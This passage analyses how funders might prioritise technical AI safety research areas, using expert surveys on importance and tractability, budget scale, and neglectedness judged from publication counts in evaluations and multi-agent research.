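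A broader exercise, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked more than 270 experts to judge risks. One respondent wrote that concentration of power is "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone". Such answers can help a funder set the risk figures in a calculation like the one above, but they don't show which research would reduce those risks most.

In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published its *Expert Survey*, in which 53 specialists rated parts of a list of 105 technical research areas for importance and tractability. Each area's promise score was the product of the two ratings, with a maximum of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Research on interactions between multiple agents also ranked consistently high, and the abstract lists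 the oversight of agents among the most promising areas.

The specialists judged how tractable each area would be with $10 million over two years. They rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable at that scale. That budget is a reasonable limit for an ordinary research programme, but funders who can give one organisation $160 million might rank the areas differently.

The score also leaves out neglectedness. Developers have a direct use for evaluations and have paid outsiders to do some of them. Their joint AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists grants for tests of AI agents' cybersecurity abilities and for one project on how sanctions regulate groups of agents. In Arb Research's review, evaluations were among the subjects with the most publications, and multi-agent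 research had about a third as many. If returns are logarithmic, the next grant would usually do more good in an area that ranks slightly lower but receives a third of the effort. Publications are a poor measure of effort, but on this evidence the specialists' ratings may favour multi-agent work more than their ranking suggests.
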